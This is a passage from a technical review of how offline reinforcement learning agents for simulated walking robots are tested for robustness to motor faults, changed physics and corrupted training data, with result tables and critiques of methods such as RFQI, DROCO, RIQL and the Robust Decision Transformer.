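Agents may fail under motor faults because their training data contain none. To test whether adding faults to the data helps, Ayabe and colleagues multiplied the actions in the expert datasets by random or adversarial faults of up to 0.3 and trained new agents on the result. Random alterations changed little. The average return under adversarial faults went from 376 to 444 on Hopper, from 595 to 437 on HalfCheetah and from 1689 to 2036 on Ant. Agents trained on adversarially altered data performed poorly even without motor faults, with average returns of 454 on Hopper, 857 on HalfCheetah and 1069 on Ant.

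This happens because only the actions were altered, while the rewards and next states still came from the original torques. Suppose the expert commanded 0.5 and the alteration added 30 per cent. The record then pairs a command of 0.65 with what happened after 0.5. An agent that copies this record sends 0.65 to a healthy motor and so reproduces the fault. This fits the Hopper results well. With healthy motors, the agents trained on adversarially altered data average 454, close to the 376 that ordinary agents average under adversarial faults. If the same fault then occurs, the motor delivers 0.845, and their average return under adversarial faults falls further, to 333.

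Dividing each recorded command by the fault factor would have kept the records consistent. A motor that is 30 per cent too strong turns a command of 0.385 into 0.5, so the outcome originally recorded for 0.5 is correct for 0.385. The failed experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this way of altering data than against altering data in general. Even with correct records, a policy that sees only the current state could not tell which fault it had. Ayabe and colleagues conclude more broadly that simple augmentation is insufficient and that online feedback appears essential.

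### Fine-tuning with faulty motors

The later study, from October 2025 and revised in February 2026, supplies that feedback after offline training. It argues that robustness requires compensation, which conservative training discourages. To get a torque of 0.5 from a motor that has lost 30 per cent of its strength, the policy must command 0.71, which may be far from anything in the data.

The agent first trained offline with TD3+BC on expert data for 5 million steps. Differential evolution against the finished policy then generated a set of faults. Next, the agent trained online for another million steps using TD3 without the cloning term. Faults appeared with probability 0.5 on Hopper and 0.1 on HalfCheetah and Ant. Each configuration had five runs, with 100 test episodes per condition. The table gives normalized scores, including those of agents trained online from scratch with adversarial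 faults.

| Robot and test | Offline only | Online from scratch | Fine-tuned without faults | Fine-tuned with random faults | Fine-tuned with adversarial faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, healthy | 111.1 | 80.9 | 88.5 | 102.5 | 84.3 |
| Hopper, random | 62.9 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 89.3 |
| Hopper, adversarial | 13.7 | 57.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah, healthy | 96.6 | 34.2 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 89.7 |
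| HalfCheetah, random | 75.0 | 30.5 | 73.4 | 82.7 | 73.8 |
| HalfCheetah, adversarial | 12.1 | 27.6 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Ant, healthy | 119.9 | 34.4 | 127.7 | 134.2 | 130.0 |
| Ant, random | 86.6 | 31.8 | 103.4 | 104.6 | 99.6 |
| Ant, adversarial | −21.0 | 24.0 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

Fine-tuning with adversarial faults gave the highest adversarial score on every robot but lowered the score on a healthy Hopper by 27 points. Fine-tuning with random faults gave the highest scores of any fine-tuned agent in the other two conditions. Keeping the cloning term during fine-tuning slowed learning and slightly lowered the final scores, as expected from the argument about conservatism.

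The adversarial scores overstate the gain from fine-tuning, because the test faults come from a search against the original offline policy. Against a fine-tuned agent, they are only a transfer attack, and an agent fine-tuned with adversarial faults has already trained on them. Fine-tuning without any faults raised HalfCheetah's adversarial score from 12.1 to 41.0 and Ant's from −21.0 to 32.9. Online experience may have made these agents more robust, or their gait may have changed enough that the old faults no longer work as well against it. A new search against each fine-tuned policy would show which explanation is right.

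The study also varied the probability of a fault over the course of training. A linear schedule raises it steadily, while an adaptive one raises it when a running average of the agent's test performance improves and lowers it when that average drops. After 3 million steps, agents trained on the two schedules scored within 3 points of each other under adversarial faults on every robot. With healthy motors, the adaptive agent scored higher by 21 points on Hopper, 4 on HalfCheetah and 7 on Ant. The Hopper difference is uncertain because the adaptive agent's score with healthy motors went from 100.2 after 1 million steps to 75.0 after 2 million and 97.5 after 3 million.

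The method also works with IQL as the starting point and SAC for fine-tuning. After 3 million steps with the adaptive schedule, the score under adversarial perturbation rose from 15.8 to 66.9 on Hopper, from 4.9 to 65.9 on HalfCheetah and from −24.0 to 113.9 on Ant. The gain on Hopper came with a drop in its unperturbed score from 107.6 to 73.6.

### Faults that change at every step

An appendix to *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* replaces the constant fault with one that changes at every step. The attacker chooses the multipliers by taking five gradient steps to minimize the critic's value, within the same limits on ε. Under this attack, TD3+BC agents without fine-tuning score 11.8 on Hopper, 35.2 on HalfCheetah and 72.1 on Ant, compared with 13.7, 12.1 and −21.0 under constant faults.

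An attacker who can change the fault at every step can also leave it unchanged, so the worst changing fault is at least as harmful as the worst constant one. The scores of 35.2 and 72.1 are therefore far above the true worst case. The attack relies on the critic and considers one action at a time, which also limits the minimum-Q attack on observations.

Training against one kind of fault did not fully protect agents from the other. On Ant, 3 million steps of fine-tuning with constant faults lowered the score under changing faults from 72.1 to 49.6, while fine-tuning with changing faults raised it to 97.1. Under constant faults, the agent fine-tuned with constant faults scored 118.5, and the agent fine-tuned with changing faults scored 103.1.

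## How is robustness to changed physics tested?

Researchers test an agent's robustness to changed physics by altering the simulator after training, for example by strengthening gravity or stiffening a joint, and running the trained policy in the altered simulator. They usually change one property at a time. The theory of robust training covers a harder case, the worst physics in a set of possibilities, and the changes used in experiments often lie outside that set.

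### The worst case over a set of models

An ordinary decision process has one transition model P, which gives the probability of each next state after action a in state s. A robust decision process has a set of such models. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, centre the set on the nominal model P°, the physics that produced the data. They admit every model for which

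distance between P(s, a) and P°(s, a) ≤ ρ, for every state s and action a

The robust value of a policy is its lowest expected return under any model in the set, and the best robust policy is the one that makes this value highest. Since the limit applies to each state and action separately, an adversary could strengthen gravity whenever the Hopper lands and restore it whenever the Hopper takes off. This freedom makes the adversary stronger than any fixed change of physics, but it also allows the worst case to be worked out one step at a time. The critic's target becomes

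r + γ × the minimum, over all P in the set, of the expected max Q(s′, a′) over actions a′

An offline agent has data from the nominal model only. Panaganti and colleagues' algorithm, RFQI (robust fitted Q-iteration), gets around this by measuring distance as total variation. The worst model then moves a share ρ of the probability from the best next states to the worst possible one. They assume that this worst state has a value of 0, like a robot that has collapsed and can't get up. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 50 with probability 0.1, an average of 95. With ρ = 0.2, the worst model sends a fifth of the probability from the first state to the collapsed one, and the average falls to 0.7 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 75. An equivalent formula needs only samples from the nominal model:

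worst average = the maximum, over η, of (1 − ρ)η − the average of max(η − V(s′), 0)

In the example, the maximum is at η = 100, which again gives 80 − 5 = 75. RFQI trains a small extra network to output η for each state and action.

The simulator for D4RL's walking robots is deterministic, so each state and action has a single next state. The maximum in this formula is then at η = V(s′), and the target becomes r + γ(1 − ρ)V(s′), an ordinary update with a smaller discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5, the values for the Hopper, the effective discount factor is 0.495, and a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its size. In practice the extra network is inexact and generalises across similar records, so RFQI may do more than shorten the agent's horizon. But Panaganti and colleagues gave RFQI and its ordinary counterpart the same γ, so their comparison can't separate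 the effect of a shorter horizon from any other effect of RFQI. The natural control would be an ordinary agent with a discount factor of 0.495.

Total variation is also a poor measure of how much the physics has changed in a deterministic simulator. If gravity rises by 1 per cent, the next state shifts slightly, so the old and new models put all their probability on different points. The distance between them is then 1, the largest possible. Almost any change of gravity, damping or friction therefore falls outside the set for every ρ below 1. Panaganti and colleagues prove that RFQI comes close to the best robust policy, given enough varied data, but this guarantee does not cover most of the changes in their experiments.

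### Changing one parameter at a time

Those experiments compared RFQI with its non-robust version, FQI, which in practice is close to BCQ. Both agents were trained on D4RL's medium datasets for Hopper and HalfCheetah, then tested as one simulator parameter was changed in steps, and their average return was plotted at each value. The table gives the normal value of each parameter and the outcome.

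| Robot | Parameter | Normal value | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | gravity | 9.81 m/s² | RFQI |
| Hopper | joint damping | 1 | RFQI |
| Hopper | joint friction | 0 | RFQI |
| Hopper | actuator range | −1 to 1 | about equal |
| Hopper | thigh joint stiffness | 0 | about equal |
| HalfCheetah | front joint stiffness (thigh, shin, foot) | 180, 120, 60 | RFQI |
| HalfCheetah | back joint stiffness (thigh, shin, foot) | 240, 180, 120 | RFQI |
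| HalfCheetah | back actuator range | −1 to 1 | RFQI |
| HalfCheetah | front joint damping (thigh, shin, foot) | 4.5, 3, 1.5 | about equal |
| HalfCheetah | back joint damping (thigh, shin, foot) | 6, 4.5, 3 | about equal |
| HalfCheetah | joint friction | 0 | about equal |

RFQI sometimes outperforms FQI by a wide margin. With the Hopper's joint damping changed by 30 per cent, RFQI gets a return of about 3000, almost as much as with normal damping, while FQI gets about 1400. On D4RL's normalized scale, these are scores of 93 and 44. In one of the HalfCheetah sweeps, RFQI stays at about 5500 (a normalized score of 47) after a change of more than 50 per cent, while FQI drops to about 4300 (37). RFQI's Hopper score is surprisingly high for medium data, on which TD3+BC and IQL usually reach 59 and 66. An older release of the dataset might explain it.

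The sizes of these changes are hard to compare. Damping can be changed by 30 per cent, but friction and the Hopper's joint stiffness are normally zero, so those sweeps have to use absolute values. Robustness also does not carry over between robots. RFQI is more robust than FQI to changed damping on the Hopper but not on HalfCheetah.

Panaganti and colleagues suspect that RFQI and FQI perform alike when the data contain little information about the parameter being changed. Their results on a second Hopper dataset fit this explanation. To make it, they trained a soft actor-critic agent online with its actuators limited to 85 per cent of their normal range, then collected a million steps from this policy, replacing its action with a random one 30 per cent of the time. On this more varied data, RFQI did better than FQI when the actuator range changed, whereas on D4RL's data there was little difference.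 RFQI also did better when they stiffened the foot joint, scoring 3200 at a stiffness of 15, compared with about 1400 for FQI. However, the policy that generated the dataset had been trained with weaker actuators, so a different actuator range was not entirely new to agents trained on this data. These results therefore don't show how well RFQI performs on D4RL.

### Restricted joints and altered bodies

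*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for transferring policies between robots with different physics, uses larger changes. It multiplies gravity or friction by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5, restricts the range of a joint, or resizes part of the body. The joint and body changes come in three levels, shown here for the Hopper.

| Change | Normal | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg joint range | −150° to 0° | −120° to 0° | −75° to 0° | −30° to 0° |
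| Foot joint range | −45° to 45° | −36° to 36° | −22.5° to 22.5° | −9° to 9° |
| Foot size | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Torso size | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The same label can cover changes of different sizes. An easy change to the foot shrinks it by a fifth, while an easy change to the torso enlarges it by half. Some loss of score may be unavoidable, because even an expert might hop slowly with a leg joint that turns only 30 degrees. Lyu and colleagues therefore publish separate random and expert returns for each altered robot, so that an agent can be scored against what that robot can do.

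*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (December 2025) uses these levels to test agents trained by cross-domain offline learning, in which an agent has a little data from the target robot and much more from a source robot with different physics. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2022) had already studied this setting in *DARA*, using source robots whose mass or joints differed from the target's, but they aimed for good performance on the unaltered target. The 2025 study also changes the target robot after training.

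Its first experiment used an existing method, IGDF, which selects the source records that best match the target's physics. The agent learned from D4RL's full expert dataset for the Hopper and from a million steps by an expert on a Hopper with restricted joints. Medium and hard joint restrictions at test time lowered its score by 40.9 and 72.4 per cent. With only 10 per cent of the target data, the losses were larger at every level of restriction. Having less target data also led to larger losses when the Hopper's body changed shape. An easy change lowered the score by 66.9 per cent with 10 per cent of the target data and by 21.8 per cent with all of it.

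The study's explanation is that an agent with little target data overfits to the physics it has seen. But removing 90 per cent of the target data also raised the source robot's share of all records from about 50 to 91 per cent, which may account for some of the extra fragility. Repeating the experiment with a proportionally smaller source dataset would help separate the two causes.

The study's own method, DROCO, trains seven models of the target's physics on the target data. For each source record, every model predicts the next state, and the critic's target is

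r + γ[V(s′) − β(V(s′) − the lowest V among the seven predictions)]

With β = 1, the agent uses only the most pessimistic prediction. DROCO applies the ordinary update to records from the target robot. It also gives large errors on source records less weight than a squared loss would.

The main comparison is between DROCO and two methods, IGDF and OTDF, that select source records by their similarity to the target data. All three learned from expert data. The target data were 10 per cent of D4RL's records, and the source data came from a robot with a restricted joint. The table gives the reported percentage losses as normalized scores. In the last kind of test it lists, an attacker picks the nearby next state with the lowest Q-value.

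| Robot and test | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, unaltered | 67.4 | 79.6 | 47.6 |
| HalfCheetah, joint range, easy | 54.4 | below 40 | below 24 |
| HalfCheetah, body shape, easy | 39.0 | 29.9 | 10.0 |
| HalfCheetah, next-state attack, 0.2 | 41.9 | 21.0 | 7.6 |
| Walker2d, unaltered | 106.0 | 98.9 | 93.7 |
| Walker2d, next-state attack, 0.2 | 81.2 | 43.6 | 23.1 |

DROCO starts behind OTDF on HalfCheetah but leads in every disturbed test, so its advantage holds in absolute scores as well as in percentage losses. It loses 42.1 per cent when the body is changed and 19.3 per cent when a joint is restricted. The study attributes the larger loss to the lack of altered bodies in DROCO's source data. Here, as with the mixed Hopper dataset, an agent seems to cope best with changes that resemble something in its training data.

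It is less clear that the pessimistic update produces DROCO's lead. Neither rival has any defence against changes after training, and the comparison includes no robust method such as RFQI or RORL. The study tuned β for each dataset and lists 0.1 for both datasets in the table, so the agent applied only a tenth of the full penalty. At that setting, DROCO is fairly close to plain IQL trained on all the records, though its loss differs. The study tested IQL on the unaltered robot, where it scored 49.7 on HalfCheetah and 90.1 on Walker2d, but did not include it in the main comparison under disturbance. In an additional experiment, fixing β at 1 slightly improved robustness and slightly lowered clean scores, which suggests that the penalty has a small effect.

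### From changed physics to a nearby next state

DROCO's theory replaces total variation with the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far the next state moves. This is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If stronger gravity moves the next state by 0.01, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01, so a modest change in physics fits inside a small set.

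Even a large change in physics may have only a small effect on a single next state. Doubling gravity, for example, adds 9.81 × 0.008 = 0.078 metres per second to a Hopper's downward speed at each 0.008-second step in mid-air. Over 25 such steps, this adds up to almost 2 metres per second.

Searching through all possible models is impractical, so the study turns the problem into a search through states:

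worst average of V(s′) over all models within ε → average, over the nominal next states s′, of the lowest V(s̄) with s̄ within ε of s′

The derivation first replaces the limit ε with a penalty λ for each unit of distance. The adversary can then treat every next state s′ separately, choosing the s̄ that minimises V(s̄) + λ × the distance from s′ to s̄. The final step turns the penalty back into a limit on each displacement, whereas the Wasserstein set limits only the average displacement. The study presents the two problems as equivalent, which is not true in general.

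Suppose the Hopper's next lean is 0.10 radians, it falls at 0.20, every state before a fall is worth 100, and a fall is worth 0. With ε = 0.01, the search reaches a lean of at most 0.11 radians, where the value is still 100. But the Wasserstein set also contains a model in which the robot leans 0.20 radians with probability 0.1 and 0.10 otherwise. The average displacement is still 0.01, but the expected value is only 90. The search therefore protects against a smaller set of models, those that move every next state by at most ε. The guarantee for changes after training holds only under the same restriction. The study's practical algorithm departs further from the theory because it replaces the search with the seven models' predictions.

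Displacing the next state moves the robot, whereas a false observation leaves it where it is, even when both come from the same box of readings. The policy observes the displaced state correctly, and the next step starts from there. Displacements can therefore build up, but the policy can also see and correct them.

The two attacks also need different objectives. A minimum-Q attack on observations should use the Q-value of each action in the true state, while an attack that displaces the robot to s̄ should use Q(s̄, π(s̄)), as the DROCO study does. This formula is correct only if the test software moves the simulated robot to s̄. If the software only passes s̄ to the policy, the test is an observation attack with the wrong objective. The formula alone does not show which procedure was used. The study also does not give the units of its perturbation scale of 0.2.

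Adding random noise to the transitions is a milder test. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, train their agent against the worst learned model in a set, then test it with Gaussian noise in twelve D4RL tasks. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the change in state, so if a joint turns by 0.02 radians in one step, the typical error is 0.001 radians. Unlike a permanent change in gravity, this noise has no preferred direction and partly cancels out over time. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) also optimises against worst-case transitions, but its main evaluation compares methods by their ordinary D4RL scores, without perturbing the transitions. Those scores show whether pessimism helps an agent learn from limited data, but they don't measure how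 well it copes with different physics.

### What single changes leave out

A robot that tolerates a heavier body and weaker motors separately may still fall when it has both. Tests that vary one parameter at a time cannot reveal this, however many parameters they cover. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), which is not a D4RL study, varies mass, inertia, friction and torque on Walker2d one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values in steps of 0.1. This gives 41 different settings, while a full grid would contain 11⁴ = 14,641. The paper also tests a quadrotor carrying a load, a task with more strongly coupled dynamics.

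Recent offline studies also keep the changes separate. *MOBODY* (2025) and *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both use ODRL's categories of gravity, friction, joint range and body shape. *GEM* (2026) scales only the masses of the robot's body parts, after training. Every method in that test, including behaviour cloning, scored close to zero on AntMaze, so the study draws no conclusion from the AntMaze results.

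Changing different parameters can also have similar effects. If a sweep doubles every mass and moment of inertia, the robot needs about twice the torque to make the same movement, so it behaves much as if its motors, joint springs and damping had all lost half their strength. Separate curves for mass and motor strength may therefore show much the same weakness twice.

Researchers can test combinations of parameters without a full grid. The evolutionary search that Ayabe and colleagues used for motor faults handles up to eight numbers at once, which could instead be physical parameters such as gravity, friction, damping and mass. Researchers would have to set a plausible range for each parameter, since a wide enough range will always include settings under which the robot cannot walk.

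## How is robustness to corrupted training data tested?

To test training-time robustness, researchers corrupt part of a D4RL dataset, train an agent on it and score the agent in a clean simulator. Most studies follow a protocol from *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which also introduced Robust IQL (RIQL), now a standard baseline. The results depend heavily on which part of the record researchers corrupt. In the paper's tests, EDAC had the best average score of all methods under random action corruption and the worst under random state corruption.

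### How the experimenter alters a record

The experimenter sets a corruption rate, usually 0.3, and a corruption scale ε, usually 1. The experimenter then picks that share of the records at random and alters the state, action, reward or next state in each. Yang and colleagues mainly use the medium-replay datasets of the three walking robots. They train for three million steps with four seeds and test each agent in ten clean episodes.

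| Element | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| State | s + λ × std(s) | the ŝ near s that minimises Q(ŝ, a) |
| Action | a + λ × std(a) | the â near a that minimises Q(s, â) |
| Reward | a number drawn evenly from −30ε to 30ε | −ε × r |
| Next state | s′ + λ × std(s′) | the ŝ′ near s′ that minimises Q(ŝ′, π(ŝ′)) |

Here std is the standard deviation of each coordinate across the dataset, λ is a vector with a separate random number between −ε and ε for each coordinate, and "near" means within ε standard deviations in every coordinate. Many papers call the last row dynamics corruption.

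A scale of 1 has a different effect on each element. It moves a state reading by up to one standard deviation, which is about 20 degrees for the Hopper's thigh angle in the medium-replay data. It replaces a reward with a random value between −30 and 30, although an expert Hopper earns only about 3.2 per step. Yang and colleagues chose this wide range because small random rewards hardly affected the agents. The effect also differs at a scale of 0, which leaves states and actions unchanged but sets the selected rewards to zero under either reward formula.

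Reward corruption is also milder than it looks. Random replacements average zero, so at a 30 per cent rate the average recorded reward for an action is 0.7 times the true one. Under adversarial corruption it is

0.7r − 0.3εr = (0.7 − 0.3ε)r

which is 0.4r at scale 1 and 0.1r at scale 2. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so a critic that averaged over enough similar records would still rank actions correctly. The factor turns negative only above a scale of 2.33. As it approaches zero, the remaining signal is easily lost in the noise. When Yang and colleagues doubled the scale from 1 to 2, IQL's score under adversarial reward corruption fell from 73.5 to 22.9 on Walker2d and from 57.3 to 24.7 on Hopper.

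### How an adversary chooses the changes

The adversarial formulas need a critic, so Yang and colleagues first train an EDAC agent on the clean data and use the average of its critics as Q. They then alter each selected state, action or next state by projected gradient descent, taking 100 steps of size 0.01 in the direction that lowers Q and clipping every coordinate to the allowed range after each step. Altering an action pairs an action that the critic rates badly with the reward and next state of the original, so the learner overrates the bad action. Altering a next state makes a good action appear to lead to a bad state.

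This attack lowers a clean agent's value estimate one record at a time. It is not the worst-case corruption, which would minimise the score of an agent later trained on the whole dataset. Finding the worst case would require training a new agent on every candidate dataset.

All seven methods in the main comparison had a higher average score under adversarial state corruption than under random state corruption. RIQL averaged 52.2 against 39.4, and CQL 48.3 against 23.7. Adversarial action corruption did much more damage than random action corruption, lowering RIQL's average from 72.7 to 53.8 and IQL's from 63.3 to 31.0.

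A larger corruption scale does not always do more harm. IQL scored 52.0 on Hopper under random state corruption at scale 1 and 69.7 at scale 2, although the runs varied widely. Corrupted states that are far from any real state may interfere less with what the agent learns about the states it meets in the clean test.

### How much of the data stays clean

In mixed corruption, the experimenter draws a fresh 30 per cent of the records for each element. With three elements, the share of records that escape all three draws is

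0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

or 34 per cent. With four elements it is 24 per cent.

The storage format changes these shares. Yang and colleagues store transitions separately, so the next state of one record and the state of the following record are two copies of the same reading. Corrupting a state alters only one copy. They argue that storage, transmission or loading into memory can damage each part of a record independently.

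Xu and colleagues store whole trajectories, in which each state appears once. If an algorithm such as IQL needs transitions, the software extracts them from the corrupted trajectory, so a corrupted state appears both at the end of one transition and at the start of the next. Suppose the Hopper leans by 0.05 radians and the corrupted value is 0.10. Both transitions then contain 0.10, which makes the critic target for the earlier one wrong too. If transitions were stored separately, corrupting the start of the later one would leave the earlier one correctly ending at 0.05.

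When 30 per cent of the states in a trajectory are corrupted, both states in a transition cut from it are clean only 0.7² = 49 per cent of the time. "30 per cent state corruption" therefore affects 51 per cent of transitions in the trajectory format, compared with 30 per cent when transitions are stored separately. Corrupting states in a trajectory also combines two of the original attacks, so the trajectory format has only three separate elements to corrupt.

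A sequence model sees even less clean data, because it reads several steps at once. The chance that a 20-step window contains no false state is

0.7²⁰ = 0.0008

or 0.08 per cent. If actions and rewards are corrupted as well, the chance is about one in two billion. A sequence model therefore has to learn from damaged windows, although with state corruption alone about 14 of the 20 states in a typical window are still correct and may help it to make sense of the other six.

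### The best method depends on the element

The next table shows averages of the scores that Yang and colleagues report for the three robots under random corruption. They store the Decision Transformer's data as trajectories, so its state and next-state results come from the same test.

| Method | State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
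| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 |
| CQL | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 |
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 51.1 | 20.7 | 60.9 | 51.1 |
| RIQL | 39.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 57.6 |

RIQL has the best overall average, 60.0 against 46.0 for the Decision Transformer and 43.6 for IQL, but it leads only under reward and next-state corruption. Behaviour cloning scores almost as well on corrupted data as on clean data, but both scores are so low that its stability is of little use.

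Yang and colleagues attribute IQL's relative robustness to its policy learning, which copies recorded actions and gives better ones more weight. They tested this on Hopper and Walker2d with mixed corruption at a 10 per cent rate. When they kept IQL's value learning but trained the policy to maximise Q directly, the score dropped nearly to zero.

IQL still fails under next-state corruption, because a false next state can have a wildly wrong value. A few enormous errors then dominate a squared loss. RIQL replaces that loss with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly once the error x exceeds a threshold δ:

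loss = x² / (2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

RIQL also normalises the observations and trains three or five critics, using a low quantile of their estimates. Standard IQL uses the lower of two critics' estimates, which can push the value estimates down without limit when next states are corrupted. In separate tests, the Huber loss helped more with corrupted rewards and next states, and the quantile helped more with corrupted states and actions. The published scores use settings tuned for each robot and corrupted element from 24 combinations, but someone with a damaged dataset would often not know which element was corrupted.

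The accompanying theorem gives little assurance at these corruption rates. It limits the loss of value due to corruption to

2R / (1 − γ)² × √(Mζ/N)

where R is the largest reward, N the number of records, ζ the total corruption and M a measure of how well the data cover the relevant behaviour, which is at least 1. Yang and colleagues point out that this term vanishes for large datasets if ζ grows more slowly than N. At a fixed rate of 30 per cent, however, ζ grows in step with N. With γ = 0.99, the bound says something useful only if Mζ/N is below 0.0001.

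On the AntMaze tasks, where rewards are sparse, Yang and colleagues had to make the test easier by lowering the corruption rate to 20 per cent and the scale for states and next states to 0.3. RIQL then averaged 34.5 and IQL 19.4, while behaviour cloning, EDAC and the Decision Transformer scored zero. The listed reward scale of 30 presumably means a range of ±30, although the main formula would give ±900.

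### Small datasets and sequence models

Xu and colleagues suspected that corruption does more harm when data are scarce, so they used smaller datasets. They kept 10 per cent of the trajectories in the walking datasets, which left 204 for the Hopper, and 1 per cent of those in the Adroit robot-hand datasets. They used the kitchen datasets whole because these were already small enough.

The Robust Decision Transformer adds three techniques to the ordinary Decision Transformer. It randomly drops parts of the network's internal representation of each input, so that the model cannot rely too heavily on any one feature. Because a false action or reward usually produces a large prediction error, it weights each training example by exp(−βδ²), where δ is the error and β sets how quickly the weight falls as the error grows. Halfway through training, it starts to replace recorded actions or rewards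 that are unusually far from its predictions. By then, 80 to 90 per cent of the actions it flagged were corrupted. It does not repair states, because training the model to predict them lowered scores on the kitchen and robot-hand tasks.

The table shows average scores under random corruption, first over the nine small-data tasks and then over the three walking robots with full medium-replay data.

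| Data and corrupted element | Behaviour cloning | RIQL | Decision Transformer | Robust Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, state | 27.2 | 25.4 | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| Small, action | 26.6 | 28.0 | 38.5 | 56.3 |
| Small, reward | 38.9 | 34.7 | 50.9 | 63.5 |
| Full, state | 26.2 | 22.7 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
| Full, action | 25.0 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 54.0 |
| Full, reward | 28.7 | 60.4 | 52.3 | 59.0 |

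With little data, the Robust Decision Transformer performs best whichever element is corrupted. With full data, it performs best only when states are corrupted, and RIQL performs best when actions or rewards are corrupted. RIQL might have done better with more training, because Xu and colleagues trained it for one million steps instead of three million and acknowledge that it may not have converged on the full datasets.

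The ordinary Decision Transformer averages 52.4 here under action corruption, but only 20.7 in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Both studies corrupt 30 per cent of the actions in the medium-replay data with the same formula and scale, and their storage formats treat actions the same way. The gap must therefore come largely from how each study built and trained the model.

Xu and colleagues ran their transfer attack, and a test with random observation noise, on agents trained on data with corrupted states, actions and rewards. The Robust Decision Transformer's lead in these tests therefore reflects robustness both to corrupted training data and to disturbances at test time. RORL failed on these tasks, but we can infer little from its failure about its tolerance of sensor noise, because the corrupted data had already prevented it from learning the tasks. In further tests with one corrupted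 element at a time, the Robust Decision Transformer kept its advantage on the kitchen and robot-hand tasks. Xu and colleagues left improvements on the walking robots to future work.

### Repairing the data or changing the optimiser

To test deletion as a remedy under ideal conditions, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, removed exactly those records whose states they had corrupted. The agents still did not regain the full performance they had with clean data, especially with 10 per cent of the data, and the sequence models could not work with trajectories broken by the deletions.

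ADG repairs the records instead, using two diffusion models. It adds enough noise to make clean and damaged trajectory segments hard to tell apart, and trains the first model only at these high noise levels, because a model trained directly on the damaged data would learn to reproduce the damage. The first model then estimates how much noise each original record contains. The second model learns from the records that appear clean and restores the rest. Any offline algorithm can train on the repaired data.

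The table gives average scores before and after this repair, over 12 tasks with full or reduced datasets. All tests use a corruption rate of 30 per cent and a corruption scale of 1.

| Corruption | IQL | RIQL | Decision Transformer | Robust Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, states | 24.9 → 37.4 | 24.7 → 40.2 | 45.0 → 58.3 | 51.9 → 57.8 |
| Random, all three elements | 19.0 → 34.0 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 51.8 → 55.7 |
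| Adversarial, states | 32.2 → 37.9 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 51.3 → 57.6 |
| Adversarial, all three elements | 33.6 → 42.0 | 27.5 → 39.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

Repairing the data raises every average score. When only states are corrupted, it also removes the Robust Decision Transformer's advantage over the ordinary Decision Transformer, which suggests that data repair and the robust design partly protect against the same errors. Under random corruption of all three elements, the robust version still leads by almost 15 points after repair.

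The last row is hard to reconcile with earlier results. On the nine small-data tasks in both studies, the unrepaired Decision Transformer averages 47.5 when an adversary corrupts states, actions and rewards, but Xu and colleagues reported an average of 22.1 when an adversary corrupted only the actions. Corrupting two more elements should not double the score, so the attacks probably differ, even though Liu and colleagues describe theirs as building on the earlier attack.

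*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (November 2025) changes the optimiser and leaves the data and loss function unchanged. The premise is that corrupted data lead training to "sharp" solutions, where a small change in the network's weights raises the loss steeply. At each update, the optimiser first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most. It then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights, which favours solutions where nearby weights also have a low loss. The study uses this procedure only for the network that estimates state values, because it lowered scores when applied to the policy or the critic alone.

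With three seeds, the change raised IQL's average score from 34.5 to 44.4 under random corruption and from 22.5 to 36.0 under adversarial corruption. IQL improved in all 12 combinations of robot and corruption, but nearly half of the adversarial gain came from Hopper with mixed corruption. The score there rose from 16.3 to 55.3 and varied greatly between runs. RIQL's average rose from 34.0 to 39.5 under random corruption and from 38.2 to 40.1 under adversarial corruption. The study describes RIQL's gains as consistent too, but its score fell in 4 of the 12 combinations.

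### Corruption that continues during fine-tuning

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, extend the protocol to agents that continue learning online. They corrupt 30 per cent of the offline data and then each new trajectory with a probability of 50 per cent. They corrupt new experience only when it is stored, so the agent still acts on correct observations and its motors carry out the actions it chose. The test therefore simulates errors in data recording rather than faults in the robot.

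RPEX, a method from He and colleagues, builds on PEX, which freezes the offline policy and trains a second policy beside it. At each step both policies propose an action, and the agent is more likely to choose the one with the higher Q-value. The researchers found that corruption leaves the offline policy with small probabilities of many poor actions, so the agent wastes online exploration on them. RPEX therefore makes the agent less likely to choose an action whose value is below the state's average, with a larger penalty for actions that the policy was less likely to propose.

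The next table averages the three robots under random corruption. Every agent starts from RIQL, and the second column shows its score before fine-tuning.

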